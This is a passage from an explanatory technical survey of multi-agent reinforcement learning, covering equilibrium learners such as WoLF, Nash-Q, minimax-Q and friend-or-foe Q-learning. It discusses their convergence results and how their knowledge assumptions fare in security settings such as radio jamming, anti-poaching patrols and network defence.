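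An agent that earns more than its equilibrium value is profiting from an opponent's mistake, which the opponent will probably correct, so it should not commit further to its strategy. An agent that earns less should change its strategy quickly. The learner does not know its equilibrium value, so it compares its payoff with that of its average strategy instead.

In Matching Pennies, two learners that follow their payoff gradients with a constant step size circle around the equilibrium, and the WoLF rule makes them spiral inward. According to Bab and Brafman, Bowling and Veloso proved that gradient ascent with this rule converges in self-play in two-player, two-action repeated games. Their evidence for larger games was experimental. Bab and Brafman also point out that an adversary that knows the algorithm could exploit it by playing a decoy strategy until the learning rates have become small,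 then switching to a best response.

### Which problem does an equilibrium solve?

Shoham and colleagues considered the two criteria useful but weak, because they ignore that the agents are playing a repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents that both use a rational and convergent algorithm settle on defecting and get −3 each per round. In the repeated game, each could instead cooperate for as long as the other does, and get −1 per round. At γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth −10, while defecting once, followed by mutual defection forever, is worth −27. Such strategies depend on past play, so the criteria leave them out.

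Their main objection was that research on equilibrium learning had never stated its problem clearly: "If (e.g.,) Nash-Q is the answer, what is the question?" They distinguished four possible problems:

- describing how people learn when others are learning too;
- controlling many agents from one centre, by giving each a procedure that leads to a good joint policy;
- finding learning algorithms that are in equilibrium with each other, so that no agent would gain by switching to another algorithm;
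- finding the best learning algorithm for an agent that faces a given class of opponents.

Nash-Q does not clearly solve any of these problems. A central designer does not need an equilibrium, because the agents cannot deviate from their programs. Independent agents may need one, but if there are several equilibria, they need something like an oracle to tell them which to play. It is then unclear why they should learn to coordinate at all.

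Shoham and colleagues thought the fourth problem was the most suitable for artificial intelligence. Their example was the Trading Agent Competition, in which teams entered programs that traded against each other. The programs mostly predicted market prices and treated them as external events; they did not compute Nash equilibria.

This criticism mostly does not apply to minimax-Q. Shoham and colleagues themselves say that a maximin strategy tells an agent what to do, whereas a Nash equilibrium strategy has "no prescriptive force". Bab and Brafman defend equilibrium play in zero-sum games on the same ground, since it secures at least the value of the game whatever the opponent plays.

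A learner can give up part of this guarantee to exploit a weak opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, always playing paper earns 1 per round against constant rock but loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors. Playing rock with probability 4/12, paper with 7/12 and scissors with 1/12 earns an average of 0.5 per round against constant rock and loses at most 0.25 per round on average against any other strategy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the opponent is to change, which neither criterion accounts for.

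### Eleven algorithms on 600 matrix games

Zawadzki and colleagues compared algorithms by average reward, regardless of their theoretical properties. They drew 600 two-player games from 13 families, including dispersion games, where the agents do well by choosing different actions, and the Traveler's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is one of the worst outcomes. Players had two to ten actions each, and the researchers scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Each of the 11 algorithms played every algorithm, including itself, in every game, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and they scored only the last 10,000.

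Ordinary Q-learning had the highest average reward, 0.714. A gradient method that must know the whole game and one of its equilibria came second with 0.710, which was not significantly lower. Random play earned 0.480. The researchers had expected the newer multi-agent algorithms to do better than Q-learning.

Minimax-Q did badly. Against every opponent algorithm, at least one alternative earned a higher average reward. This was partly because most of the games were not zero-sum, so the opponent was usually not trying to minimise the learner's payoff. However, the maximin guarantee does not depend on the opponent's payoffs, and minimax-Q still earned less than its maximin value in 28.9% of runs. Q-learning, which has no such guarantee, did so in only 1.8%.

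Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that minimax-Q had trouble learning the payoffs. Its exploration schedule gave about 400 random moves per match, and a game with ten actions per player has 100 joint actions. Cautious play then avoided many of the joint actions the learner still knew little about. Chance could also explain some of the failures, since even a small shortfall counts as a failure. A learner that correctly plays a mixed maximin strategy against a perfect opponent will end up slightly below the maximin value about half the time.

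One way to test the third problem on Shoham and colleagues' list is to treat the choice of algorithm as a matrix game whose payoffs are the average rewards. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, Q-learning against itself was an equilibrium in 90.2% of the samples, so a player whose opponent used Q-learning usually had no reason to use anything else.

Playing close to a Nash equilibrium was generally associated with higher rewards, but reaching one did not guarantee a good result. The AWESOME algorithm almost always reached an equilibrium in self-play, but it earned less in self-play than against other algorithms. It used the first equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm found, without checking whether another was better for both agents.

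The test conditions suited Q-learning. Play was stable in at least 87.0% of the runs involving each algorithm, and an agent facing a stable opponent needs a best response. The games also had only one state. The researchers used published settings for most algorithms without tuning them, and Q-learning has few settings to tune. They did not test Nash-Q.

### Friend-Q and foe-Q with unfamiliar partners

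Bab and Brafman tested Markov games with several states. Besides friend-Q, foe-Q and WoLF, they used two algorithms that learn a model of the game:

- OAL is Wang and Sandholm's algorithm for common-interest games, which chooses actions by biased adaptive play.
- R-max assumes that any joint action it has rarely tried leads to the highest possible reward. It plans with this optimistic model, so it keeps exploring until it has tried the promising joint actions often enough.

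One common-interest game was Hu and Wellman's two-goal grid game, with a shared reward of 48 when both agents are at their goals. The best policies take four steps. In the trials shown in the table, both agents used the same algorithm and moves always succeeded. The table shows how many of 100 trials found such a policy within ten million rounds.

| Algorithm | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Friend-Q | 62 |
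| Friend-Q with a shared order for breaking ties | 49 |
| Friend-Q with shared tie-breaking and joint exploration | 100 |
| OAL, with two exploration methods | 26 and 49 |
| R-max | 100 |

Surprisingly, coordinating how the agents broke ties did not help friend-Q, because exact ties between good joint actions were rare late in training and early failures to coordinate had provided useful exploration. Exploring at the same moments did not help either when each agent picked its own exploratory action, and friend-Q found a four-step policy in only 47 of the trials. It succeeded in every trial when the agents also agreed on which joint action to try.

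Results changed when partners used different algorithms. In a version with unreliable moves, friend-Q paired with OAL earned 4.7 per step, close to the 5 that agents earned with partners of their own kind. In a second game it earned 2.3 instead of 3.8. R-max relies on its partner to follow the same exploration plan, and Bab and Brafman judged it completely inadequate for cooperation in mixed teams. They recommended R-max when one designer controls all the agents, and friend-Q when it is unknown how a partner coordinates.

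The competitive games are a more direct test of the maximin guarantee. In one, an attacker on a 3×3 grid tries to get past a defender to the far column. The players split 40 points at each step, and the attacker gets all 40 when it succeeds and 15 otherwise. The attacker averages about 21.4 points per step at equilibrium and about 16.3 when both players move randomly. In self-play, foe-Q came within 0.5 of the equilibrium value in the first million rounds.

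Against R-max, a foe-Q attacker did well at first, then fell to about 17 points and hardly improved. R-max explored at the start, which let weak attacks succeed, so foe-Q learned Q-values that were wrong against good play. By the time R-max had learned to defend, foe-Q rarely explored and its learning rates were too small to correct those values quickly. It therefore earned far less than the amount it is supposed to guarantee against any opponent.

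Bab and Brafman acknowledge that the starting values may have contributed. Foe-Q's estimates began at 0, but the correct value of the opening position was about 1,050 for the attacker, so untried joint actions looked bad and foe-Q avoided them. Foe-Q did better in a game of tag where moves sometimes failed at random, because the failures took the players to positions they would not have chosen.

WoLF usually earned more than the equilibrium value against R-max until R-max had finished learning. It adapted faster because it stored values only for its own actions and sought a best response to the opponent's current play. It did worse in one variant of a larger attack-and-defence game, in which attacks in the lower rows gave the highest rewards. This variant removed the intermediate rewards that had led the attacker to those rows step by step, and WoLF earned less than the equilibrium value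 as the attacker until play converged. The researchers still preferred WoLF for competition against unfamiliar learners.

### Learning only from one's own rewards

WoLF does not need to observe the opponent's actions, but it lacks a general proof of convergence. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that does not need to observe them either, and proves that it meets both criteria in zero-sum Markov games under conditions on how the agents move between states. Each agent needs only the state, its own reward, its own available actions and a bound on the rewards. It does not need to be told that the game is zero-sum, or even that there is another agent.

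The agent keeps a local Q-value q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate value v(s) for each state. It learns as follows:

1. In state s, play action a with a probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature.
2. Move v(s) a small step β towards the average of the local Q-values, weighted by the probabilities of the actions.
3. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and move q(s, a) towards r + γv(s′) by a step of α divided by the probability of a, or by a step of 1 if that is smaller.

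The rule in step 1 is a smoothed best response. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the agent plays the better one 73% of the time at τ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at τ = 0.1. The division in step 3 compensates for the agent updating rare actions less often. The agent updates an action with probability 0.1 one time in ten, but with a step ten times as large.

The main idea is to use two step sizes so that v changes more slowly than q. An ordinary Q-learner immediately uses the highest new Q-value of the next state, so every change in the opponent's behaviour also changes the values of earlier states. If v were fixed, each state would be a zero-sum matrix game in which smoothed best responses lead to an approximate equilibrium. The slow updates of v then approximately follow Shapley's method for computing the values of the whole game.

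In the simulations, α = 1/c^0.9 and β = 1/c, where c is the number of visits to the state. The difference in speed grows so slowly that β is still a quarter of α after a million visits.

If both agents use the algorithm and the temperature falls to 0 slowly enough, their state values converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1, and weighted averages of their past strategies converge to an equilibrium. The proof requires every state to be reachable from every other, whatever the agents do. If the temperature stays slightly above 0, a weaker condition suffices, but the agents only get close to the equilibrium.

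An agent learns a best response if its opponent settles on a fixed mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, it would learn to favour paper against an opponent that nearly always plays rock, and two copies of it would learn to play each action a third of the time on average. Neither result covers an opponent that keeps changing its strategy to mislead the learner, like the one Arslantas and colleagues built. Once minimax-Q has learned the correct values, its guarantee holds against that opponent too.

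### What convergence costs with so little information

The theorem of Sayin and colleagues does not limit the training time, and its result about strategies concerns averages. An average can be an equilibrium even if the current strategies never are. For example, two players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors may each play every action a third of the time, although an opponent could beat either of them at any moment. Researchers therefore also study last-iterate convergence, in which the agents' current strategies approach an equilibrium.

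*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the number of samples agents need for their current strategies to approach an equilibrium. These agents also see only states and their own rewards. They hold the state values fixed for a number of steps while they learn to play the resulting stage games, then update all the values and repeat. To come within ε of an equilibrium in expectation, they need about 1/ε⁸ samples, ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. Halving the error therefore takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times for V-learning, whose guarantee is for a mixture of past strategies.

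An earlier version of this work had no polynomial bound because smoothed best responses can make some actions extremely rare. In a matrix game with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the proof guaranteed only that each action had a probability of at least about 1 in 485 million at τ = 0.1. Chen and colleagues solved this by making the agents choose uniformly at random a fraction τ of the time, which raises the minimum in this example to 5%. The same 1/ε⁸ bound holds for learning a best response to a fixed opponent, although they note that this is a single-agent problem and should require much less data.

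Later work shows how much of this is unavoidable in zero-sum matrix games. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games ...* (2026), results from 2025 and 2026 established the best possible convergence rates for agents that see only their own payoffs. The next table lists these rates and the number of rounds each implies for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants.

| What converges | What the agent sees | Error after t rounds | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
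|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategies | Own payoffs | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Current strategies, in expectation | Own payoffs | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Current strategies, with high probability | Own payoffs | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Current strategies, with high probability | Own payoffs and opponent's actions | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

The last row is the paper's own result. Limited information makes the current strategies converge more slowly than their averages, and seeing the opponent's actions, as minimax-Q requires, removes this slowdown. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that with exact feedback on all actions, current strategies can converge even faster than their averages. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the problem in games with more than one state.

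### Outside zero-sum games

The convergence proofs rely on the agents having opposite interests, which general-sum games do not guarantee. In the algorithm of Sayin and colleagues, each agent keeps its own state values, so the two agents' values need not be negatives of each other at first. The proof shows that they become negatives in the limit, which makes every stage game zero-sum.

Learning by best responses can cycle forever. In fictitious play, each player always chooses the best response to how often the other has played each action. Shapley gave an example in 1964 that amounts to rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 for a draw. Under fictitious play, the players move around the six outcomes that are not draws, spending longer on each as time goes on, and their frequencies never settle. Together they get 1 per round, more than the 2/3 they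 average at the equilibrium, where they draw a third of the time.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved more generally in 2003 that no rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it continuously adjusts each agent's strategy using only the current strategies and that agent's own payoffs.

Some classes of games are easier. Chen and colleagues point to methods for Markov potential games, which include common-interest games. In a Markov potential game, a single function reflects how much any agent gains by changing its strategy. For certain other general-sum games, finite-sample guarantees require the agents to coordinate their learning. For example, one agent may keep its strategy fixed while another learns.

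Convergence is also less useful in these games, because the agents may settle on a poor equilibrium. In the risky game from the discussion of friend-or-foe Q-learning, two independent learners can each end up with 2 instead of 10.

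## Why do the knowledge assumptions fail in security problems?

Researchers have proposed these algorithms for defending radio networks, wildlife reserves and computer systems. Attackers in these problems gain by keeping the defender ignorant, so the defender often lacks the information the algorithms need. How much this hurts depends on the algorithm and on how the defender handles the missing information.

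### Attackers hide their goals

After a break-in, a company can count its own losses, but it cannot observe what the stolen files were worth to the thief. A Nash-Q defender needs that value after every step because it updates a Q-table for the attacker as well as its own. The defender can guess the value, and a small example shows how the quality of the guess affects the defender's results.

A defender can cover only one of two targets, and an attacker attacks one of them without seeing which is covered. An attack on the covered target fails. The table gives the defender's losses.

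| Defender covers | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 0 | 4 |
| **Target 2** | 10 | 0 |

If the defender covers target 1 with probability p, it loses 10(1 − p) on average when the attacker hits target 1 and 4p when the attacker hits target 2. These losses are equal at p = 5/7, where the defender loses 2.86 on average. Covering target 1 with this probability is the maximin strategy, and no attacker can make the defender lose more than 2.86 on average, whatever its goals.

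Now suppose the defender believes that a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker at target 1 and 9 at target 2. In a Nash equilibrium, both targets must be equally attractive to the attacker, so 1 − p = 9p and the defender guards target 1 with probability p = 0.1. The attacker hits target 1 with probability 2/7, and the defender again expects to lose 2.86. But if the belief is wrong and the attacker hits target 1, the defender loses 10 × 0.9 = 9 on average.

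The two strategies have the same expected loss because the attacker's probabilities of 2/7 and 5/7 depend only on the defender's losses, and an attacker that wanted to do as much damage as possible would use the same ones. Replacing the values 1 and 9 with any other positive numbers changes how the defender plays in equilibrium, but the defender still expects to lose 2.86. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler drew attention to games with this property in 1972. A defender seems to have little reason to play the equilibrium strategy in such a game, since the maximin strategy secures the same payoff without any assumption about the attacker.

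### What a public commitment is worth

Knowing the attacker's goals becomes valuable if the defender can commit to a strategy in public. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* that research on security games commonly uses the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the defender commits to the strategy that is best for it, given that the attacker observes the strategy and plays a best response. For example, an attacker who has watched patrols for several weeks knows how often the guards visit each target, but not where they will be today.

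Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows that the attacker's values are 1 and 9, and publicly commits to covering target 1 with probability 0.1. The attacker expects 0.9 from either target. If it picks target 2, the defender loses only 0.4 on average. The word "strong" refers to the assumption that an indifferent attacker chooses what suits the defender. The defender can avoid this assumption by covering target 1 with probability 0.11. The attacker then expects 0.99 from target 2 and 0.89 from target 1, so it strictly prefers target 2, and the defender loses 0.44 on average.

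A margin this small leaves almost no room for error about the attacker's values. The next table compares several commitments. Its last column shows how highly the attacker must value target 2, relative to target 1, to choose it.

| Probability of covering target 1 | Loss if target 2 is hit | Loss if target 1 is hit | Attacker chooses target 2 if the ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.44 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
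| 0.34 | 1.36 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0.4 |

A defender that knows only that target 2 is worth at least twice as much to the attacker as target 1 can guard target 1 with probability 0.34 and lose 1.36, less than half the maximin loss. Rough knowledge is therefore useful if the defender leaves a wide enough margin. But a defender that believes target 2 is worth 9 times as much, and so guards target 1 with probability 0.11, will lose 8.9 if it is actually worth 8 times as much. The first three strategies are each better than the maximin strategy only if the defender is more than 5/7, or about 71%, sure that the attacker will hit target 2.

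Wang and colleagues note that the Stackelberg, Nash and maximin solutions coincide in a zero-sum game, so the defender gains nothing by committing. If the attacker valued the targets at 10 and 4, the defender would do best to cover target 1 with probability 5/7, whether or not it announced this. In general-sum games the solutions differ, and none of the three algorithms uses the commitment value in its updates. A Nash-Q defender that had somehow learned the attacker's true values would cover target 1 with probability 0.1 and back up a loss of 2.86. Its Q-values would not include the benefit of commitment, even though it had the knowledge needed to gain from it.

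### Interests that are only partly opposed

Commitment works in the two-target game because both sides prefer an attack on target 2 to an attack on target 1. A zero-sum model rules out shared preferences like this one. Yet *A Survey on Applications of Model-Free Strategy Learning in Cognitive Wireless Networks* (Wang, Kwasinski and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers usually apply minimax-Q to attack-and-defence problems that they model as zero-sum games. The survey *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) explains that zero-sum models are popular for jamming because radio users and jammers have opposite objectives.

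Jamming probably fits minimax-Q better than most security problems. In a 2011 study, Beibei Wang, Yongle Wu and colleagues considered radios that may use a channel only while its licence holder is silent, and attackers that try to jam them. At each stage the radios observe which channels are free and how good they are, and infer the attackers' behaviour from which channels were jammed. The survey *When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security* (2022) reports that the minimax-Q policy did better than a short-sighted learner and a random defence. The radios' reward comes from their own throughput, so they need no information about what the attackers gain.

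In *Competing Mobile Network Game*, Gwon, Dastangoo and colleagues (2013) tested all three algorithms in a simulated contest between two radio networks, Blue and Red. Each network had two transmitters and two jammers, which chose among ten channels in every time slot. A network earned a reward of 1 for each successful transmission and 1 for each enemy transmission it jammed. Only Blue learned, while Red either stayed on fixed channels or chose them at random. With minimax-Q and Nash-Q, a central agent controlled the whole Blue network. With friend-or-foe Q-learning, each Blue radio learned separately and knew which other radios were friends and which were foes.

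Minimax-Q settled faster than Nash-Q and earned slightly more, and friend-or-foe Q-learning achieved similar rewards without central control. Gwon and colleagues concluded that minimax-Q suits an aggressive environment better than Nash-Q, and *When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security* repeats this conclusion. The evidence is weak because neither version of Red reacted to anything Blue did. The simulations were also short, at 2,000 slots each. If a network never puts two of its own radios on the same channel, it has 1,260 ways to choose channels for its transmitters and jammers. The two networks therefore have about 1.6 million joint actions, so nearly all the Q-values must have kept their starting values.

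Even this contest is not zero-sum. If a Blue and a Red transmitter choose the same channel, their signals collide and neither network receives a reward, so both gain by choosing different channels.

A model can also become zero-sum through the way it counts costs. *Minimax Least-Square Policy Iteration for Cost-Aware Defense of Traffic Routing* (Zhan and Jin, 2024) studies a system that sends each arriving job to the shortest of several queues. An attacker can pay to misdirect jobs, and a defender can pay to secure the routing. The defender minimises the total length of the queues plus its own costs minus the attacker's costs. If an attack would lengthen the queues by 2 and cost the attacker 3, the model counts it as a gain of 1 for the defender, which therefore has no reason to pay for protection. An attacker that has a cheaper tool or does not care about the expense would attack anyway,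 and the defender's queues would grow by 2.

The defender in this model needs no prior information about the attacker's strategy, but it must know the attacker's costs to calculate its own score. Its maximin guarantee applies to this adjusted score, so its real costs can exceed the guarantee by whatever the attacker spends.

Conversely, a minimax strategy may be too cautious against a real jammer. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) treats the minimax equilibrium as the most a radio user can achieve against a formidable jammer, and looks for policies that do better. It acknowledges that a user who departs from the equilibrium may do worse.

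### Actions that the defender sees late or never

All three algorithms require the learner to observe the other agent's action, but in Gwon and colleagues' simulation an attacker can block this information. Blue's radios share what they have sensed over a control channel. If Red jams that channel, Blue's agent gets no information about the slot, skips its update and pauses for the next slot.

In other problems the defender rarely sees the attacker. Klima (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Security and Sustainability*, models rangers and rhino poachers who move on a grid one square at a time. The rangers get a reward for catching the poacher, and the poacher gets one for reaching a rhino. The rangers always know their own position but only occasionally learn the poacher's, for example from villagers or drones. In the experiments they saw the poacher at every step, at every second, third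 or fourth step, at random times, or never.

Occasional sightings do not give the rangers enough information for a joint-action update. If they see the poacher at one moment and then one square further east three steps later, nine sequences of moves could explain the change, even if the poacher never stands still, so the rangers cannot tell which three joint actions occurred. Klima therefore gave up on learning joint-action values and had the rangers estimate where the poacher was.

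The resulting method, BayesRQ, assigns a probability to each square the poacher might occupy, based on how the poacher moved in the past and on an initial guess that poachers head for rhinos. At each step, the learner updates the Q-value for every possible state in proportion to that state's probability. If the poacher is in one square with probability 0.7 and in another with probability 0.3, and α = 0.1, the learner moves the first square's Q-value 7% of the way to its target and the second's 3%.

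Klima found that BayesRQ performed nearly as well as a learner that always sees the poacher. In the experiments with fewer sightings, the poacher reached the more distant of two rhinos more often. The method relies on the poacher's habits changing only slowly. A poacher that behaves differently whenever a drone is overhead would mislead the rangers, because they would reliably observe only its behaviour under surveillance.

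The poacher in this model also has better information than the rangers. It knows how often they have visited each square, and it takes the safest route to the least risky target. The poacher resembles the observing attacker in Stackelberg games, although the rangers are still learning and have not committed to a strategy.

In the green security game of Wang, Shi and colleagues, the ranger and the poacher each see only the other's footprints in the square they occupy. The poacher sets snares, and each snare has a certain chance of catching an animal at every step, so the ranger may suffer a loss long after the action that caused it, when the poacher is already elsewhere. A good strategy has to account for the whole history of footprints. The three algorithms cannot be used here in their basic form because they assume that both agents see the current state.

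### Attacks held in reserve

An attacker can also hide an action by not using it. It has good reason to do so if the attack stops working once the defender discovers it, as with an exploit for an unknown software flaw. Minimax-Q's convergence proof assumes that every joint action keeps recurring, but such an attack may happen only once.

Suppose the earlier game had a third target, where the defender would lose 20. If all the estimated losses start at 0 and the attacker does not attack target 3 during training, minimax-Q never learns that an attack there would do damage. It covers target 1 with probability 5/7, target 2 with probability 2/7 and target 3 never, so it loses 20 when the attacker finally hits target 3. The true maximin strategy covers target 3 with probability 2/3 and target 1 with probability 1/3, and loses at most 6.67 on average.

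Pessimistic starting values do not solve this problem. If every estimated loss starts at 20, the defender expects to lose 20 from an attack on target 3 even when it covers target 3. All its strategies then have the same worst case, so the linear program ranks them equally. The defender needs outside information about what the attack would do.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, build such information into the update. They assume that an attacker seizes control of the learner with a small probability κ and takes whichever of the learner's own actions is worst. The value of the next state is then

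V(s′) = (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a) + κ min Q(s′, a)

where both the maximum and the minimum run over the learner's own actions. Suppose one state has actions worth 10 and −50, and another has actions worth 8 and 6. Ordinary Q-learning prefers the first state. With κ = 0.1, the first state is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the second is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8, so the learner prefers the second.

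This learner can prepare for an attack without experiencing one. It doesn't need to see an opponent's actions or rewards, because the attacker's options are the learner's own actions. But it needs to know roughly how likely an attack is and what form it would take. In Klima's thesis, learners that assumed an attack probability of 0.1 still did better than standard methods in most tests when the actual probability was between 0.025 and 0.2, so a moderate error in the probability matters little. However, the learner is no better prepared than before for a kind of attack that the model leaves out, such as the one on target 3.

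### An attacker that knows the learning rule

Some attackers also study how the defender learns, like the strategic player that steered a Q-learner in repeated matrix games. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) extends that work to a Markov game in which an attacker and a defender compete over a network of three linked assets, such as servers.

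Each of the three assets is either compromised or secure, so the network has eight states. The links make some assets more valuable than they would be alone. When all three are secure, their values are 11, 7 and 22. In each round, each side chooses one asset or does nothing. An attack on the most valuable asset succeeds 43% of the time if the defender is not protecting it and 23% if the defender is.

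The defender uses ordinary Q-learning and treats the attacker as part of the environment. The attacker still knows the learning rule and tracks the defender's Q-values, but must now also plan for changes in the network's state. The defender has 36 Q-values, including those for the end of the game. Dividing the range of each into 100 intervals, as in the study of matrix games, would give 10⁷² combinations, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate how much each situation is worth to the attacker.

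Arslantas and colleagues found that this attacker earned considerably more than one that used ordinary Q-learning itself. It also did better than a greedy attacker that had the same knowledge but maximised only its immediate reward, so planning ahead helped. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from manipulating the defender's learning and how much came from planning which assets to compromise first. Adding an attacker that planned ahead but treated the defender's current strategy as fixed would have separated the two effects.

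When the defender explored more, the omniscient attacker had less of an advantage over a Q-learning attacker, because the defender's behaviour depended less on its Q-values. But the omniscient attacker's total reward rose, presumably because a defender that acts more randomly protects the network less well.

The paper also bounds how far the attacker's plan can be from optimal. With the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.95, and a temperature of 1, this bound is larger than the attacker's highest possible total reward unless every possible Q-table is within about two millionths of a sampled one. The evidence for the attack therefore comes from the experiments.

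The defender in this study is not a minimax-Q learner. A converged minimax-Q strategy would keep its guarantee even against this attacker.

A defender that estimates the attacker's goals can also be deceived. Suppose an attacker wants to hit target 1 but knows that the defender infers its goals from its behaviour. It can attack target 2 exclusively until the defender concludes that the attacker values target 2 nine times as much as target 1 and covers target 1 with probability 0.1. If the attacker then switches to target 1, the defender loses 9 per attack on average. The opponent models that Gallego and colleagues propose as an alternative to equilibrium learning face this risk unless they detect the switch quickly.

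### Can a simulator supply the missing rewards?

A common reply to these problems is that the defender can learn in a simulator, which records both sides' actions and rewards at every step. The defender needs this information only during training. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* takes this approach in CybORG, a program that simulates attacks on a computer network. A Blue agent defends the network by analysing and restoring machines or setting up decoys, while a Red agent scans the network, breaks into machines and tries to disrupt them.

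Training follows the same four steps as DNQ, which Xie and colleagues tested on a bidding game, but here the critic, the neural network that predicts payoffs, also accounts for future rewards. The critic receives both sides' observations, while each agent's own neural network receives only that agent's observations, so Blue can act in a new game without seeing Red's actions or observations. The reply therefore succeeds on this point, as long as the simulated computer network behaves like the real one.

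The simulator, however, contains no evidence about what real hackers want, and the researchers set Red's reward to the negative of Blue's. With this assumption, Nash-Q backs up minimax values and doesn't need a separate record of Red's rewards. If the training works, Blue gets a strategy that limits its losses whatever a real intruder's goals are. This is a good reason to use a simulator, but it would also apply to minimax-Q.

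If the programmer instead invents separate rewards for the attacker, training in the simulator may not reveal that those rewards are wrong. Suppose the simulator uses the two-target game with attacker values of 1 and 9. A Nash-Q defender learns to cover target 1 with probability 0.1 and loses 2.86 on average in training, as its Q-values predict. More training would not reveal the error, because every simulated attacker has the same values. A real attacker that values target 2 only five times as highly as target 1 would do better by attacking target 1, and the defender would lose 9 on average.

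The zero-sum approach needs a test of how much a determined attacker could gain against the trained defender. After 1,000 rounds of training, the researchers tested Blue against only one opponent, which follows a fixed, aggressive script. Over games of 1,000 steps, Blue's average total reward was about −5,663, with a standard deviation of about 4,350. The paper gives no score for any other defender against this opponent, so it is hard to tell whether this result is good.

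The paper also reports about 107 successful attacks per game, which it defines as Red's attacks on the network. Their steady accumulation means that Blue never stopped them, but the paper interprets it as a sign of Blue's growing offensive strength.

Training a new challenger against the finished Blue agent, as Littman did with his soccer policies, would have been more informative. Wang, Shi and colleagues make a similar step part of training in their poaching game. They compute an equilibrium among the strategies found so far, train a new best response for each side, add these to the collection, and repeat. In small games the result was about as good as an established solver's, and in large games it was much better than the other strategies they tried. They still relied on expert advice to choose the poacher's starting strategy, and they warn that a newly trained response can be too specialised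 to work against other opponents.

Even the most thorough training of this kind covers only the attacks in the simulator. If its programmers leave out target 3, both sides can train until neither finds an improvement, and the defender will still lose 20 when a real attacker hits that target.

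## Can a learner predict its opponent instead of assuming an equilibrium?

A defender that does not know what an attacker wants can still try to predict its next move from its past behavior. Gallego and colleagues introduced a version of Q-learning that uses such predictions in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018). Their model, the threatened Markov decision process, has states, actions for both agents and transition probabilities, as a Markov game does, but it replaces the opponent's reward function with a forecast p(b | s), the probability that the learner assigns to the opponent's action b in state s.

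### Averaging over a forecast

The learner stores a Q-value for each joint action and uses the shared update with this solution operator:

Val(Q(s′)) = maxₐ Σ_b p(b | s′) Q(s′, a, b)

The learner averages the Q-values of each of its own actions over its forecast of the opponent's action, and uses the highest average as the value of the state. It also plays the action with the highest average, except when it explores at random.

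Suppose the next state is the stage game that illustrated minimax-Q, with the learner's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4 | 0 |
| **Down** | 1 | 3 |

If the learner expects its opponent to play Left with probability 0.8, Up is worth 3.2 and Down is worth 1.4, so the value of the state is 3.2. With a reward of 1, an old estimate of 2, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.2 = 3.88 and the new estimate is 2.94. Under minimax-Q, the value of the same state was 2 and the new estimate was 2.4.

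The value the learner computes is at least 2 under any forecast, because a learner that knows the opponent's strategy can always earn at least 2 against it. This value is therefore never lower than minimax-Q's, but the learner isn't guaranteed the payoff it expects. If the opponent plays Right after all, Up earns 0.

For a fixed forecast, the operator is a non-expansion, because averaging and taking a maximum cannot enlarge the difference between two payoff tables. Gallego and colleagues use this to prove that the Q-values converge if the opponent's policy is stationary and the learner knows it or has a good estimate. The Q-values then converge to those of a best response to that policy.

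Ordinary Q-learning also finds a best response to a stationary opponent. The forecast is more useful when the opponent changes its strategy. If the probability of Left drops to 0.2, Down becomes the better action, with an average payoff of 2.6, and the learner can switch to it without relearning any payoffs. However, the convergence theorem does not cover an opponent that changes, and the values of earlier states reflect the old forecast until further updates correct them.

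### Counting the opponent's actions

The simplest forecast assumes a level-0 opponent, which does not reason about the learner at all. The learner counts how often the opponent has taken each action, as in fictitious play. It adds these counts to a set of starting counts, which express what it believed beforehand:

p(b) = (α_b + h_b) / Σ_c (α_c + h_c)

Here h_b is the number of times the opponent has played b, and α_b is the starting count for b. Statisticians call the starting counts a Dirichlet prior. If the starting counts for Left and Right are both 1, and the opponent then plays Left seven times and Right once, the forecast for Left is 8/10. A defender with good intelligence about an attacker could begin with larger counts, so that a few early observations would not outweigh them.

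Old observations make the forecast slow to adjust when the opponent is adapting. After 100 rounds of Left, it takes 100 rounds of Right to bring the forecast back to even. Gallego and colleagues therefore also use a version that multiplies all counts by a factor λ before adding each new observation. At λ = 0.8, the forecast is in effect based on about five actions, and after a long run of Left, four Rights in a row are enough to make Right the more likely prediction.

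### Reasoning about a reasoning opponent

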